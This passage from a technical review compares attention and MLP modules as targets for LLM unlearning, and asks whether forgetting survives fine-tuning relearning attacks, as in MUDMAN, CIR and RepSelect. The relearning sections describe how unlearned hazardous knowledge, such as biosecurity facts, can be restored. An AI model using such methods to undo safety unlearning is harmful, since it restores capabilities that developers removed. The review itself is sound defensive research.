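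Their explanation is dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. OPT and Galactica used it in their MLPs, and Pythia didn't. They suggest that dropout makes each MLP neuron more specialised, and that adding it to attention could do the same for attention neurons. This is plausible, but Pythia is the only model without dropout, and the models differ in other ways, including training data and activation function. Training two models that differ only in dropout would test this explanation. If it is right, the MLP advantage may not carry over to recent large models, which are usually trained without dropout.

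The results also depended heavily on the unit of deletion. On the top-ten measure, removing whole attention heads gave gaps of only 15.1 for OPT and Galactica and 18.9 for Pythia, roughly half or less of what single attention neurons gave. Whether attention looks like a poor target can therefore depend on how finely the method can select parts of it. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task, keeping code and forgetting the Pile, the ranking of the methods changed, and some ways of deleting attention neurons did worse than random deletion.

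Unlike the OLMo runs, this design has the advantage of recording the whole path from the intact model to the fully pruned one. But the largest gap can occur at an unacceptable level of damage. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, pruning that cut performance on code by about 80% also cut performance on the Pile by 20%. When performance on the Pile fell by only 5%, performance on code fell by about 35%.

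Deleting MLP neurons could also damage the model abruptly. In LLaMA-2-7B, two steps that each removed 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced MMLU accuracy to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't see this when they deleted attention neurons alone, and they suspect that a few MLP neurons with very large coefficients are critical to the model. Predicting code is a broad skill, so their results are better evidence of how specialised neurons are than of where a model stores a fact such as a phone number.

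### Masking heads and neurons

Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025) set out to check this claim about pruning in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, but they trained the selected parts instead of deleting them. Their method, MAPE-Unlearn, gives every attention head and every MLP neuron (which they call a filter) a mask value of 0 or 1, and training updates only the weights of parts with a 1. BERT-base, an older model that doesn't generate text, has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so the method chooses among about 37,000 units instead of 110 million weights.

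To choose them, Bao and colleagues treat the mask values as continuous numbers that multiply each part's output and expand the loss around the intact model. For the version that aims to keep the retain loss low, the score of part $i$ comes out as

$$\sum_{x \in D_f} \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\, \hat{I}_i(D_r)$$

where $m_i$ is the mask value and $\hat{I}_i(D_r)$ is the average squared gradient with respect to $m_i$ on the retain set. Parts with high scores get a 1. A second pass then swaps parts in and out within each layer to allow for interactions between them. One oddity is that the expansion estimates what would happen if a part were switched off, while the method uses the result to decide which parts to train.

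The main experiments use a mask that covers both module types and freezes 90% of the parts. On the 10% split of TOFU with LLaMA-2-7B, adding the mask to NPO raised the p-value on TOFU's test from 0.03 to 0.90 and utility from 0.47 to 0.54. Adding it to gradient ascent raised utility from 0.33 to 0.51 but made the result on TOFU's test even worse. Restricting the updates can help, but these runs can't separate the effect of restricting heads from that of restricting neurons.

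A smaller experiment on BERT-base does separate them. Bao and colleagues trained only heads, only MLP neurons, or both, froze different shares of the parts, and designed the runs to reach comparable levels of forgetting. The ranking depended on the unlearning method and on how much they froze:

- With a second-order method, which takes a single step using an estimate of the loss's curvature, training only neurons was stable and worked well, and training only heads did worse.
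- With methods based on fine-tuning, training only neurons worked better when they froze up to half of the parts, and training only heads worked better when they froze 70 to 90%.

A model that stored the relevant information only in its MLPs shouldn't produce this reversal, at least if the masks picked sensible parts. The reversal suggests that a few well-chosen heads can be a better target than a few neurons, even where attention as a whole is a worse target than the MLPs. However, the forget set held 128 examples from classification and question-answering datasets, and the goal was for the model to treat them like examples it had never seen, which is quite different from making it lose a fact.

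### Which matrices get LoRA adapters

Many unlearning experiments use LoRA, where the researcher must choose the matrices that get adapters. The original LoRA paper recommended Q and V for ordinary fine-tuning, and PEFT, a widely used library for training adapters, targets the same two by default in LLaMA models. Someone who accepts that default freezes every MLP, as well as K and O, perhaps without meaning to test the effect of module type. If unlearning then fails, the loss or LoRA itself can seem to be at fault.

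*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) tested whether the recommendation holds for unlearning. The task was to stop GPT-Neo-125M from reciting 32 passages of its pretraining data, each 200 tokens long. The researchers attached rank-32 adapters to Q and V, to all four attention matrices, to the two MLP matrices, or to Q, V and the MLP matrices. A run succeeded if, within 20 epochs, the model recited the passages no better than text it had never seen.

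Adapters on Q and V alone did not meet this criterion within 20 epochs. Runs that included the MLP matrices succeeded more often than runs on attention alone, even when the latter covered all four attention matrices. The researchers therefore adapted Q, V and both MLP matrices in their main experiments.

Part of this result is explained by the number of trainable weights. In one block of this model, rank-32 adapters have about 98,000 trainable weights on Q and V, 197,000 on all four attention matrices and 246,000 on the MLP. The MLP adapters are therefore 2.5 times as large as those on Q and V. They are only 1.25 times as large as those on the whole attention layer, yet training the MLP still gives better results. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that MLP weights have an advantage beyond their number.

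This result comes from a very small model, though, and from verbatim recitation. The learning rate was also the same for every choice of matrices, so an attention-only run that needed more than 20 epochs counted as a failure even if it would have succeeded with larger steps. Replacing gradient ascent with a bounded loss, which lowers the probability of the true token and raises that of the most likely alternative, preserved more of the model's abilities but sometimes made forgetting too slow. Initialising the adapters with FILA restored the speed, and the bounded loss with FILA gave the best performance after unlearning for every choice of matrices.

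By contrast, *Where Identity Lives* states that its method attaches adapters only to the MLP layers selected by tracing, so attention stayed frozen.

### Size, learning rate and stopping point

In the OLMo runs, training all layers caused the most forgetting, followed by training both weight types in six layers, MLPs alone, and attention alone. The number of trained weights decreases in the same order. OLMo-7B's blocks have the same dimensions as LLaMA-2-7B's, so the MLP-only run trained twice as many weights as the attention-only run. The result is equally consistent with MLPs storing the facts and with forgetting being faster whenever more weights are trained.

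Some evidence from image-and-text models suggests that the size of the trained component matters. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports unlearning experiments that trained only the component connecting images to the language model. The success rate of attacks fell by 95% in IDEFICS, where this component consists of many attention layers, but by only 36% in LLaVA, where it is a small two-layer MLP. The paper attributes the difference to a small component being unable to carry enough of the change. This fits the gradients the two components absorbed, which were 162 in IDEFICS and 13 in LLaVA. InstructBLIP doesn't fit, since its connector absorbed 60 but the attack success rate fell by only 7%, so size is probably one of several factors.

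Correcting for matrix size can also mislead. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote new information into trained models and found that attention absorbed 74% more information than the MLPs per weight in the adapted matrices, but about the same amount per trained adapter entry. The experiment gave every matrix an adapter of the same rank, which has more trainable entries relative to a small matrix than to a large one. In LLaMA-2-7B, for instance, an adapter on an attention matrix has 46% more trainable entries per underlying weight than one on an MLP matrix. Per trained entry, attention scored 117, the full MLP 118, and the up and gate projections together 130.

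Location in the network mattered more than module type. Late MLP layers absorbed 113 bits per million trainable parameters, compared with 49 for early layers and 46 for middle ones. For each point of performance lost on a general language test, the MLP's up and gate projections absorbed 911 bits, attention 705, the full MLP 594 and the down projection only 210. Unlearning may not follow the same pattern as learning, but several unlearning methods deliberately edit the MLP value vectors, which are stored in the down projection. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), which compares matrices by how well unlearning survives relearning, also finds the up and gate projections to be better targets.

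Using the same learning rate for MLP-only and attention-only runs can also skew the comparison, because each module type may need its own. Bao and colleagues searched over learning rates about ten times higher for their masked runs on BERT than for full updates, and used rates three to four times higher on WMDP. If smaller sets of weights generally need larger steps, an attention-only run at the rate that suits the MLPs will do worse than it would at a higher rate.

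Conversely, a learning rate that is safe for attention may be too high for the MLPs, given the runaway MLP growth that Garg and colleagues found. This might explain why the MLP-only run on OLMo-7B lost so much of the knowledge it was meant to retain, since Agrawal and Huang used a loss from the same family as Garg and colleagues. Agrawal and Huang report no learning rate, but a lower one might have reduced the damage.

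Stopping every run after eight epochs is also arbitrary, and the stopping point can matter a lot. Agrawal and Huang's competition entry looked cautious after eight epochs on the public dataset. When the organisers ran it on a private dataset about twice the size, it had a much better combined score for forgetting and retention (0.964) and a membership score of 0.894, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 0.275, close to guessing. Agrawal and Huang attribute this drop to overfitting on the larger dataset and suggest that larger models need fewer update steps. Their paper describes the entry both as training the lower layers and as updating those layers' MLPs, so it isn't clear whether attention was frozen.

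### A comparison at matched utility

A fairer experiment would compare how much each run has forgotten when all of them have lost the same amount of utility. For LLaMA-2-7B it would need at least four kinds of run, all at the same depths:

| Weights trained | Trainable weights per block |
|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 67 million |
| All MLP matrices | 135 million |
| 5,461 of the 11,008 MLP neurons, chosen at random | 67 million |
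| Both module types | 202 million |

The third run matches the size of the attention layer, and researchers should repeat it with several random choices of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the attention layer is smaller, 3,413 of the 14,336 neurons would match it. With adapters, researchers can match the sizes by adjusting the rank instead. In LLaMA-2-7B, rank 11 on the four attention matrices and rank 8 on the three MLP matrices each give about 360,000 trainable entries per block.

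Each kind of run would need its own search over learning rates, with the same fixed weight on the retain loss throughout. The researchers would save the model often during training and plot forgetting against utility. They could then compare how much each run had forgotten at, say, 95% of the original utility, as Lee and colleagues did for sets of MLP value vectors. They would also need to choose the utility measures in advance, because the choice can change the ranking. In the OLMo experiment, the MLP-only run scored best of the four on MMLU but worst on retained knowledge among the three runs confined to layers 0 to 5.

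If the full MLP did better than attention but the random half of its neurons did not, the MLP's advantage would come from its size. If the random half also did better, MLP weights would be better targets weight for weight, as the storage account predicts. Attention might match the random half at some depths and not at others. The experiment should therefore cover both early and late layers, because the MLPs that enrich the subject tend to be early and the heads that extract answers tend to be late. It should also test reworded questions, because the attention edit by Meng and colleagues changed the answer to the original prompt and little else.

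The models that Agrawal and Huang already trained allow a rough comparison at equal retained knowledge. Blending the MLP-only model's weights with the original weights would undo part of its unlearning. One could increase the share of original weights until retained knowledge rose from 0.839 to 0.958, the attention-only run's level, and then measure forget-set knowledge. A result well below the attention-only run's 0.614 would mean that the MLP-only run forgot more for the same loss of retained knowledge. A result near or above 0.614 would mean that its apparent advantage came from carrying unlearning further, with a similar tradeoff between forgetting and retention.

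## Whether the choice of module makes forgetting harder to reverse

Comparing runs at equal utility shows how much each model has forgotten when unlearning stops, but the forgetting may not last. Anyone who can download a model's weights or fine-tune it through an API can train it further, and a short run often restores the old answers. If changes to one module type were harder to reverse, that would be a strong reason to target it, even if both types looked equally good before the further training.

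Forgetting can reverse because unlearning only blocked access to a fact that is still in the weights, as Hong and colleagues argued, or because it damaged something more general that the fact depends on. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight update that makes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris. The same update worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. A model can therefore forget "Paris" because unlearning disrupted how it processes the word "capital", and training on the capitals of other countries would then restore the fact.

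### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, researchers make a model unlearn the forget set, fine-tune it, and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge it regains. If the fine-tuning data contains the forgotten facts, the model may learn them again, as a model that never knew them would. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by splitting the forget set into two independent groups of facts, fine-tuning on one and testing on the other. The fine-tuning data then contains no information about the tested facts, so any that the model recovers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

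A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it, so *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) doesn't count a model with collapsed utility as robust. Milder damage seems to matter too. Sondej and Yang ran the same fine-tuning attack after 50 unlearning runs. The forgetting achieved before a run's retain loss rose by 0.1% survived the attack, but most later forgetting was reversible. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold elsewhere. But most comparisons of module types, including Agrawal and Huang's, involve far more damage than that. Agrawal and Huang also didn't test relearning.

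### The MUDMAN comparison of matrices

The most direct comparison comes from *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, whose researchers tested individual matrices and scored them after relearning. MUDMAN is an unlearning method that works as follows:

1. It copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, so that the unwanted knowledge stays active. This is a form of meta-learning, and the copy is called the adversary.
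2. It computes the unlearning gradient on the adversary and rescales it to a fixed size, because these gradients shrink as unlearning proceeds.
3. It applies the update to the original model, but only to weights where the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign.

To decide which matrices to train, the researchers ran experiments on Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, with either Python code or text about molecular biology as the forget set. An automated search tried hundreds of settings for each method and rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. Each remaining run then went through a fixed amount of relearning (120 training passes for Llama and 300 for the smaller models) and was scored by its loss on the forget set afterwards. A higher loss means that less of the ability came back.

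Training the gate projection helped most consistently in the two models that have one. In Pythia, which has no gate, the best choice was the up projection, the first of its two MLP matrices. V, O and the up projection of the gated models were other candidates. Training Q, K or the down projection damaged retained abilities so much that the researchers recommend against it. Pythia stores Q, K and V as a single matrix, so they couldn't train these separately.

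This ranking doesn't follow module type, since each type contains matrices that worked and matrices that didn't. It also fits poorly with the view that unlearning should change what MLPs store, because the down projection holds the MLP value vectors and was among the worst targets. Matrix size can't explain the down projection's poor result, since the gate, up and down projections are equally large. Size may explain part of the gap between the gate projection and attention, because in Llama-3.2-1B the gate projection has 4 times as many weights as O and 16 times as many as V.

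However, a matrix can score well because training it causes little damage, which allows more unlearning before the run reaches the limit, or because the forgetting it produces is hard to undo. The reasons for rejecting Q, K and the down projection concern damage. Measuring durability separately would also require the loss before relearning, in runs that had forgotten the same amount.

The relearning stage was also short and used the same dataset as unlearning. A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post by the same team, noted that without relearning curves it's hard to tell how much of the resistance came from stopping the attack too early. One of the researchers replied that their next paper would include these curves and use independent facts. The damage limit was loose too, since a rise of 0.05 on a typical retain loss of about 2.5 is 2%, twenty times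 Sondej and Yang's later threshold.

### Why a switched-off neuron might resist relearning

The MUDMAN paper suggests that the gate projection's ability to switch neurons off is the likely reason it works best. It argues that training can update neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights of an inactive neuron, which prevents relearning. This explanation is easiest to check for an MLP that uses ReLU and has no gate.

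Let $k$ be a neuron's key (its row of the up projection), $w$ its value vector, and $e_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output at position $t$. The neuron's coefficient is $f(k \cdot x_t)$, so the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_t f(k \cdot x_t)\, e_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = \sum_t f'(k \cdot x_t)\,(e_t \cdot w)\, x_t$$

When the match $k \cdot x_t$ is negative, ReLU's output and slope are both zero. If the match is negative at every position in the relearning data, both sums are zero and neither $k$ nor $w$ changes.

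The toy MLP with three neurons shows how much this can matter. It forgot "900" both when neuron 1's value vector was set to zero and when the neuron's key was changed so that it no longer matched, but the two edits differ in how easily relearning reverses them. After the value edit, the neuron's coefficient is still 3, so the gradient on its value vector is large, and one step of plain gradient descent on that vector with a learning rate of 0.5 brings the probability of "900" back above 98%. After the key edit, a small change to the key would be enough to reverse the forgetting, but gradient descent on this prompt can't make that change because the gradient on the key is exactly zero.

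So switching a neuron off can make forgetting harder to reverse while leaving the fact in the weights. Even with ReLU, relearning may still recover the fact. Other text in the relearning data may activate the neuron, training may change the earlier layers that supply $x$, and other neurons can learn the answer if the data contains it. An attacker could also search the down projection directly.

In a gated MLP, the coefficient is $f(z)\,y$, where $z = g \cdot x$ comes from the neuron's row $g$ of the gate projection and $y = u \cdot x$ from its row $u$ of the up projection. At a single position, the three gradients are

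$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = f(z)\,y\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = f(z)\,(e \cdot w)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = f'(z)\,y\,(e \cdot w)\,x$$

If $f$ were ReLU, any negative $z$ would make all three gradients zero. Unlearning can also make the neuron's output zero by changing $u$ until $y = 0$, but $u$ still receives a gradient as long as the gate is open, so relearning can restore the neuron. The same is true of $w$ if unlearning sets the value vector to zero. Only the gate can block all three gradients, which would explain why the gate projection did better than the up and down projections.

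However, none of the three models uses ReLU. The two gated models use SiLU, $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, and Pythia uses GELU, which has a similar shape. SiLU is smooth and never becomes exactly flat:

| Gate match $z$ | $f(z)$, which scales the gradients on the up and down projections | $f'(z)$, which scales the gradient on the gate projection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 1.09 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
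| −5 | −0.033 | −0.027 |
| −10 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |

A neuron with $z = -1$ is therefore not fully off, and relearning can reopen its gate. At $z = -5$, the gradients are 1 to 3% of their size at $z = 3$. The relearning in the MUDMAN experiments used plain gradient descent, which makes steps shrink in proportion to the gradients. Adam rescales its steps, so an attacker using it would move the same weights at nearly the normal speed.

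Part of the argument still holds, for a different reason. SiLU has its lowest point at about $z = -1.28$. If a neuron used to help produce the answer, a slightly negative $f(z)$ makes it push weakly against the answer, and relearning will try to remove that push. If $z$ is above −1.28, the nearest way to do so is to raise $z$, which reopens the gate. If $z$ is below −1.28, the nearest way is to lower $z$ further, towards the flat part of the curve, so even Adam would push the neuron further off on that prompt. This is a calculation for one neuron and one prompt, and a real update adds up many prompts, some of which may have the gate open.

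MUDMAN doesn't report how many neurons its unlearning switched off, and two other points in the paper count against the explanation. The paper describes several attempts to make the relearning gradients vanish directly, such as silencing the residual stream that feeds the first MLP matrices, and ordinary unlearning gradients worked better than all of them. The paper also suggests that meta-learning helps because training the adversary on the forget set reactivates dormant circuits. If a little training can do that, an attacker could presumably do it too. The explanation and this hypothesis can both be true only if many dormant circuits contain neurons that are still partly active.

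### Editing the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tests whether forgetting lasts longer if the updates go to the layers where the model looks up a fact. The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and covered the sports that 1,567 athletes play and general facts from the CounterFact dataset.

For the athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct sport from the hidden state at each layer. Accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they first used patching to identify the heads and MLPs that write the answer to the output, then chose the MLPs that had the most effect through those components.

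They compared these lookup MLPs with components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. Both methods rank components by their effect on the model's output. As other baselines, they trained all the MLPs, randomly chosen components, or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters, and all runs used fine-tuning with a retain loss.

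Most of their experiments replaced the right answer with a wrong one, which is editing. One removed the answers without a replacement, by lowering the probability that the model gave "basketball" for basketball players. The multiple-choice column shows how often the model still picked the right sport when the question came in a format that unlearning hadn't used:

| Weights trained | Forget set, original prompt | Forget set, multiple choice | Retained facts | MMLU |
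|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Components chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |

Training the components chosen by attribution patching seemed to remove the knowledge completely when tested with the original prompt, but most of it was still available through the other format. Training the lookup MLPs worked much better. Avoiding attention doesn't explain this advantage, since training all the MLPs left more knowledge intact than training the whole model. A weakness of the test is that the right answer was basketball for every player in the forget set, so a model could do well just by avoiding that word. Choosing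 at random among the four sports would score 0.25, and two of the models scored below that.

Guo and colleagues tested relearning on models they had edited to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. They retrained each model on the true sports of half of these athletes, with adapters on every linear layer, and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

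The difference is large, but it is mainly between lookup and tracing. Guo and colleagues describe training the whole network, all the MLPs or random components as competitive with the lookup edits in this test, though the lookup edits remained the best. One of the selections that allowed up to 63% recovery consisted only of MLPs, chosen by causal tracing, so restricting updates to MLPs doesn't by itself make forgetting last. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so a score of 20% probably means that the model was still giving many of the wrong answers the edit had taught it. This shows that the edit was durable, but not that the original fact was gone.

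The other tasks didn't distinguish the methods. In the CounterFact tests, no selection recovered more than 7%. When the edit changed every basketball player's sport to golf, every model recovered completely, because a model that learns that half of them play basketball can infer that the rest do too.

Guo and colleagues explain their results by arguing that output-based methods pick the components that extract an answer, so other routes can still reach the fact. This resembles the argument against blocking retrieval in attention. Yet the extraction stage they identified for 16 CounterFact facts contained about 1,028 million MLP weights and only 27 million attention weights, so most of the contrast is between MLPs at different depths. They also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented an athlete's sport, but left them out because earlier research had assigned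 that role to MLPs. No run trained attention alone, so the experiment didn't test how durable forgetting in attention would be.

### Depth and direction in later experiments

Later work suggests that the choice of layers and the kind of update both matter after relearning. Sondej and Yang modified only MLPs, partly because they assumed knowledge is stored there and partly because attention would have been harder to implement. They unlearned cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B in different ranges of layers and measured multiple-choice accuracy after a fine-tuning attack. Accuracy was lowest for layers 6 to 12, at 37.4%, and highest for layers 18 to 24, at 48.2%. Layers 6 to 12 overlap only partly with the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues found, and accuracy was second lowest for layers 24 to 30, at 41.0%, which would be unexpected under a theory of early lookup.

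The unlearning method CIR removes the most common directions from a module's activations and gradients before computing each update, so that unlearning changes what is specific to a fact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) confirms that CIR makes forgetting harder to reverse but finds that some knowledge still returns. Adding a technique that targets the minor components of the representations reduced the recovery further.

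Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, measured how much of an attacker's update falls in the 50 directions in which an MLP's input varies most on the forget set. In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions received 34% of the measured update from a fine-tuning attack and 33 to 41% of the update from standard unlearning methods, so the attack changes the same parts of the weights as the unlearning did. RepSelect suppresses these directions before updating the gate, up and down projections, and only about 6% of its update fell in them. After relearning, the probability of the correct answers to held-out biosecurity questions was 3.8% with RepSelect, compared with 14.8% with NPO and 16.8% for a model that had never been unlearned. All methods were allowed the same small amount of damage.

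This result doesn't fit easily with the MUDMAN ranking, because RepSelect also trains the down projection. The down projection may be a poor target only when the update contains directions the model also uses for ordinary text. Sondej and colleagues don't report results for each matrix, so this is a guess.

In their one reported measurement for attention, averaged over Q, K, V and O in layer 10, the attack put 33% of its update into the top 50 directions, compared with 32% for the MLP matrices. Attention and MLP weights thus seem equally exposed to this kind of reversal, and the same remedy might work in both. Sondej and colleagues trained only MLPs because that was simpler to implement, and they suggest testing their method on attention's K and V matrices.

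### How far the small-model results carry

The MUDMAN ranking comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters that were made to forget Python or a broad body of biology text. Like Pochinkov and Schoots's results on code, it may not hold for single facts. Larger models may also have more neurons that could take over from one that unlearning has switched off. Guo and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but their strongest relearning result covers a few dozen athletes and three possible answers.

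The origin of the knowledge also matters. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU and similar benchmarks because tests on facts inserted by fine-tuning may overestimate how well forgetting lasts. This is a reason for caution about relearning results on synthetic facts, such as those of Boglioni and colleagues.

Repeating the MUDMAN comparison on a larger model would be feasible. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and colleagues needed about 6 GPU-hours per search, with 30 rounds of unlearning and relearning in each. At that rate, one search for each of the seven matrices would take about 40 GPU-hours. The new comparison could use facts from pretraining and test relearning on independent facts.
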